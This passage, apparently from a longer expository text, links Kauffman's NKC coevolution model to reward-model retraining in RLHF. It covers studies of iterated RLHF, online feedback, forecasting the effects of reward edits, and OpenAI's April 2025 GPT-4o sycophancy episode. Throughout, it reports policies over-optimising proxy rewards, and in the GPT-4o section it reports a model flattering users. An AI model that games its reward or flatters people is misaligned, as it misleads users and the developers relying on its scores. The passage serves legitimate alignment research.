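Both species start in state 0 with a fitness of 0.7. The first changes to state 1 and rises to 0.9, which drops its partner to 0.1. The partner then changes to 1 and rises to 0.3, which drops the first species to 0.3 as well. Each change improved the fitness of the species that made it, but both species ended at 0.3 instead of 0.7. They stay there because either one would fall to 0.1 if it changed back alone. Game theorists call a state where no one can do better by changing alone a Nash equilibrium, and this example is the prisoner's dilemma.

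With longer strings, a partner's moves are random with respect to a species' own tables, because the partner chooses them for its own benefit. Changing one of the partner's traits alters, on average, C of the species' N contributions, and the new values average 0.5. If the contributions averaged 0.70 before, the expected loss is 0.20 × C/N. With N = 24, that is 0.008 for C = 1 and 0.067 for C = 8. This is the reversion to the mean described earlier for a good start, except that here the species itself has not moved.

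### When the species settle

Kauffman and Johnsen found that a group of species either reaches an equilibrium, where each sits on a local peak given the others' states, or keeps changing for as long as the simulation runs. In one run, eight species with N = 24, K = 13 and C = 1 changed in bursts until about generation 1,600 and then stopped for good. As a rough guide, species settle quickly if K is larger than C × S and take a very long time if it is smaller. In another experiment they kept N = 24, K = 10 and C = 2 and varied the number of species:

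| Species | C × S | Contributions redrawn if every partner moves once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 23% | equilibrium within 2,000 generations, at fairly high fitness |
| 8 | 16 | 46% | no equilibrium in 8,000 generations |
| 16 | 32 | 73% | no equilibrium in 8,000 generations; fitness barely above 0.5, with drops below 0.4 |

The third column is calculated from the model's definition. A contribution stays the same after one partner's move with probability 22/24, and after all S − 1 partners' moves with probability (22/24)^(S − 1). With 16 species, up to three quarters of a species' contributions can change between its turns, so it accumulates hardly any gains.

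A high K helps here even though it leads to low peaks on fixed landscapes. Newman and Palmer explain in *Models of Extinction* that a species on a rugged landscape finds a peak after a few changes, so it disturbs its partners only a little. On a smooth landscape it changes many traits on its way up, and each change may cause its partners to start changing again. Vidgen and Padget (2009) rebuilt the model independently in *Sendero* and got the same pattern for pairs of species with N = 24. Fitness was highest at K = 2 when C was 1, and at K = 16 when C was 8. With C = 8 and K = 2, none of their 100 pairs settled. *On Sexual Selection* (2021) reports that, for N = 20, fitness after 20,000 generations fell significantly once C was at least as large as K.

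This guide is only approximate. Kauffman and Johnsen also placed 25 species on a five-by-five grid, where each had at most four partners, and set C = 1. Average fitness was highest at a K of about 8 to 10, well above C times the number of partners. They suggested that evolution would tune K towards this best value. Newman and Palmer object that selection favours individual species, not an ecosystem's average fitness, which seems right.

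More search can lower fitness in this model too. When Kauffman and Johnsen let pairs of species change several traits at once, with C = 1, sustained fitness was highest at two or four simultaneous changes and fell beyond that. Coupling between the species may not fully explain the drop, because changing very many traits at once also does badly on fixed landscapes.

### A moving policy and a moving score

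People use "a shifting target" to describe two different problems in fine-tuning. When the reward model is fixed, every answer keeps its score, but the policy moves to answers whose scores are less reliable. Retraining the reward model changes the scores themselves, so an answer that scored 2 points last week may score 1 today.

Only the second case resembles the NKC model, and only partly. The policy's new answers become training data for the next reward model, so each reshapes the other. But the frog's tongue evolves for the frog's benefit, whereas developers fit the new reward model to judgements of what they want, and what they want may not change. If the score falls suddenly after retraining, the new reward model may be correcting an earlier overestimate, while the policy is as good or bad as before. Comparing raw scores does not show whether the policy got worse, because each new reward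 model may have a different zero point.

The three-site example in which the proxy's errors grew along the route shows what retraining can do. The walker had climbed from 000 to 111, where the proxy was 0.80 and the truth 0.40. Suppose the developer now measures the true value of the four strings on the route and corrects the proxy for those strings only:

| String | Old proxy | New proxy |
|---|---|---|
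| 000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 110 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 111 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 011 | 0.70 | 0.70 (unchecked) |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.60 (unchecked) |
| 010 | 0.45 | 0.45 (unchecked) |
| 001 | 0.40 | 0.40 (unchecked) |

A walker that restarts from 000 goes to 100 and stops there, at a true value of 0.70, the best on the original route. A walker that continues from 111 and moves to the highest-scoring neighbour stops at 011 instead, where the score is also 0.70. The labels corrected every error the walker had already found, but 011 has no label, so its true value is unknown and could be lower than 0.40.

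With eight strings, a few more rounds would label every string. A language model has far too many possible answers to label them all, so retraining can succeed only if the new reward model generalizes from labelled answers to unlabelled ones.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a weak KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. The researchers repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

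They varied what passes from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| preference data | latest round only, all rounds, or a sample of constant size | all rounds |
| reward models | latest only, mean score, lowest score, or averaged weights | little difference with the small proxies |
| policy | latest policy, a blend of earlier weights, or the original supervised model | the original supervised model |

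In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score at such distances, however the researchers combined the data. Keeping all the data gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

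Keeping all the data also gives later proxies more of it. The fourth proxy trained on about 4,000 comparisons and the first on 1,000, and more comparisons reduce over-optimisation even if they all come from the starting policy. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons help separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. They also did much better than the first round, so fresh comparisons must be more useful than the same number of old ones. A run with 4,000 comparisons collected entirely at the start would show how much more useful they are.

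The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the data. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved in every round. The researchers attribute the difference to a loss of variety after long optimisation, when a policy gives nearly the same kind of answer each time and even a corrected reward model has few better answers to reinforce. Blending the latest weights with earlier ones steadily improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs.

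Restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because each round discards the previous round's training. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the blended runs might catch up after more rounds. Both the blended runs and the ensembles gained a lot from larger proxies, and with 160-million-parameter proxies the ensembles came close to the results of keeping all the data. Because the models were so small, the ranking of methods may not hold for current systems.

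### Feedback while training continues

If a developer labels new answers often enough, the policy may never move far from the labelled answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built training loops on this idea. In one version, they trained against a proxy until true performance started to fall, collected expert judgements of the current answers, updated the proxy and resumed training. They used strong language models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for alignment research experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

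The proxy was a copy of the model in training, acting as a judge. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of what direct training on the expert's scores achieved, which was a gain of 39 points out of 100 for the stories. The results for the stories depended on how the judge learned from the expert:

| How the judge learned | Expert judgements | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | only to decide when to stop | 8% |
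| a grading guide in its prompt, rewritten after each round | about 3,000 in all | up to 35% |
| fine-tuning on the expert's full written assessments | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| the same, with more data | 20,000 at first, 10,000 per update | 100% |

Rewriting the grading guide stopped helping after the first update. In later rounds, training on the judge's scores sometimes lowered the expert's scores even though the two still correlated. Agreement on the current answers therefore did not guarantee that the next updates would help. On the research plans, grading guides did no better than the untrained judge, while fine-tuning recovered the full gain.

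Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as in the last row. Each update made this judge agree with the expert again on the policy's current answers, but each time the policy over-optimised again within 200 steps. The judge trained on written assessments held up even when updates were 800 steps apart. Both judges had equally recent labels, so the difference must come from what each learned from its labels. A written assessment gives reasons, which probably apply to more answers than a number does. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the difference between 200 and 800 steps is large.

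If relabelling only postpones the problem rather than repairing it, each new reward model should fail after about as much optimisation as the last one. That happened with the judge trained on numbers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, later reward models still worked at distances that had ruined the first policy, so the new labels did repair part of the fault, though the plateau after three rounds suggests that the repair was incomplete.

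Even when training directly on the expert's score, Ye and Benton had to stop early because the policy's outputs lost their variety if training went on too long.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers also change reward models deliberately, for instance to stop rewarding length. They usually find out what the policy does in response only after an expensive training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict the response from samples of the current policy, scored by the old and the new reward model. If f is some feature of an answer, such as its number of headings, and Δr is the new score minus the old one, then

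change in the average of f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr),

where Cov is the covariance among answers to the same prompt and κ reflects the amount of training. The formula follows from an idealised update that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(κ · score) and rescales the total to 1. For small κ, the average of any feature then shifts by κ times its covariance with the score.

Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability. They have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and only the two longer ones have headings. An edit adds 0.4 points to answers with headings. The covariance of Δr is 0.1 with having headings and 20 words with length. With κ = 0.5, the forecast is that the share of answers with headings rises from 50% to 55% and the average length from 250 to 260 words. The exact idealised update gives the same figures after rounding. Length increases although the edit does not directly reward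 it, because the answers with headings are also the longer ones.

To test the forecast, the researchers made eight edited reward models that valued headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources differently, plus an unedited control. They trained six policies against each for 200 updates. They excluded two of the edited models, under a rule fixed in advance, because answers grew until many hit the length limit. For the rest, the formula correctly predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where its forecasts agreed across the six policies, and it explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length. A forecast based solely on the change in each formatting feature's value explained only 50%, mainly because it missed the changes in length.

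Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that if developers remove a reward model's preference for length, optimisation may shift to other features that correlate with length. A test on length alone would then make the repair look better than it is. Developers can use the covariance formula to anticipate such shifts, but only in features they measure.

The formula can also forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward, but only for a short time. Over updates 20 to 30, the predicted order of the six remaining edits closely matched the observed order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By updates 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. A developer who picked the best edit after 30 updates would have ended up with one of the worst. The reversal also occurred with a different training algorithm. The exact correlations are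 uncertain because there were only six edits.

Wang and colleagues found that the late increase in the gap tracked how far the policy had moved. A covariance computed at the start of training describes the incentives at that point, but these change as the policy's answers change. The team recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint in runs where the reward for formatting had been cut, and found that the incentive had doubled in one case and changed sign in another. A short trial of an edited reward model can therefore mislead even when the edit stays fixed.

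The forecasts were more accurate when the researchers replaced the proxy, which had trained on 3,000 comparisons, with one of three models trained on 20,000 or 80,000. With all three, the gap shrank and gold reward rose, and the models ranked in the same order after 200 updates as after 30. With only three models, the matching order could be luck, but the improvement fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that additional data helps more than clever ways of combining reward models.

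### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it changed the rewards of a system with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

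A small calculation shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. The combined reward puts weight w on the ratings and 1 − w on the main reward, so the candid answer leads by 0.4 − w. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty is β = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters this often:

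| Weight on users' ratings | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% |

In an invented example, two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight produce 12% flattery when tested separately and 50% when combined. OpenAI's account gives no weights, but the steep rise in the middle is a general property of the exponential formula.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Like Baumann's software designer, OpenAI had kept the old version, so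 it could easily undo the mistake.

The proxy changed in this case, and OpenAI's account does not show that training for too long made the model worse. The case resembles Ethiraj and Levinthal's firms, which performed worse when they switched to a new goal.

Fresh labels did not help in this case because they measured the wrong thing. They were users' ratings from real conversations with the deployed model, which are about as fresh as labels get. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy a flattering answer at first but end up worse off for believing it.

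Retraining on new labels can close the gap between a reward model and its labels, at least near the answers people have judged, but not the gap between the labels and what the developer wants. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Ye and Benton, like those by Gao and colleagues, leave out this second gap, so their results are a best case. In the GPT-4o update, more ratings of the same kind would probably have made the flattery worse. OpenAI's remedies were to give long-term satisfaction more weight, test for sycophancy before each launch, and let testers' doubts block a release even when the measurements look good.
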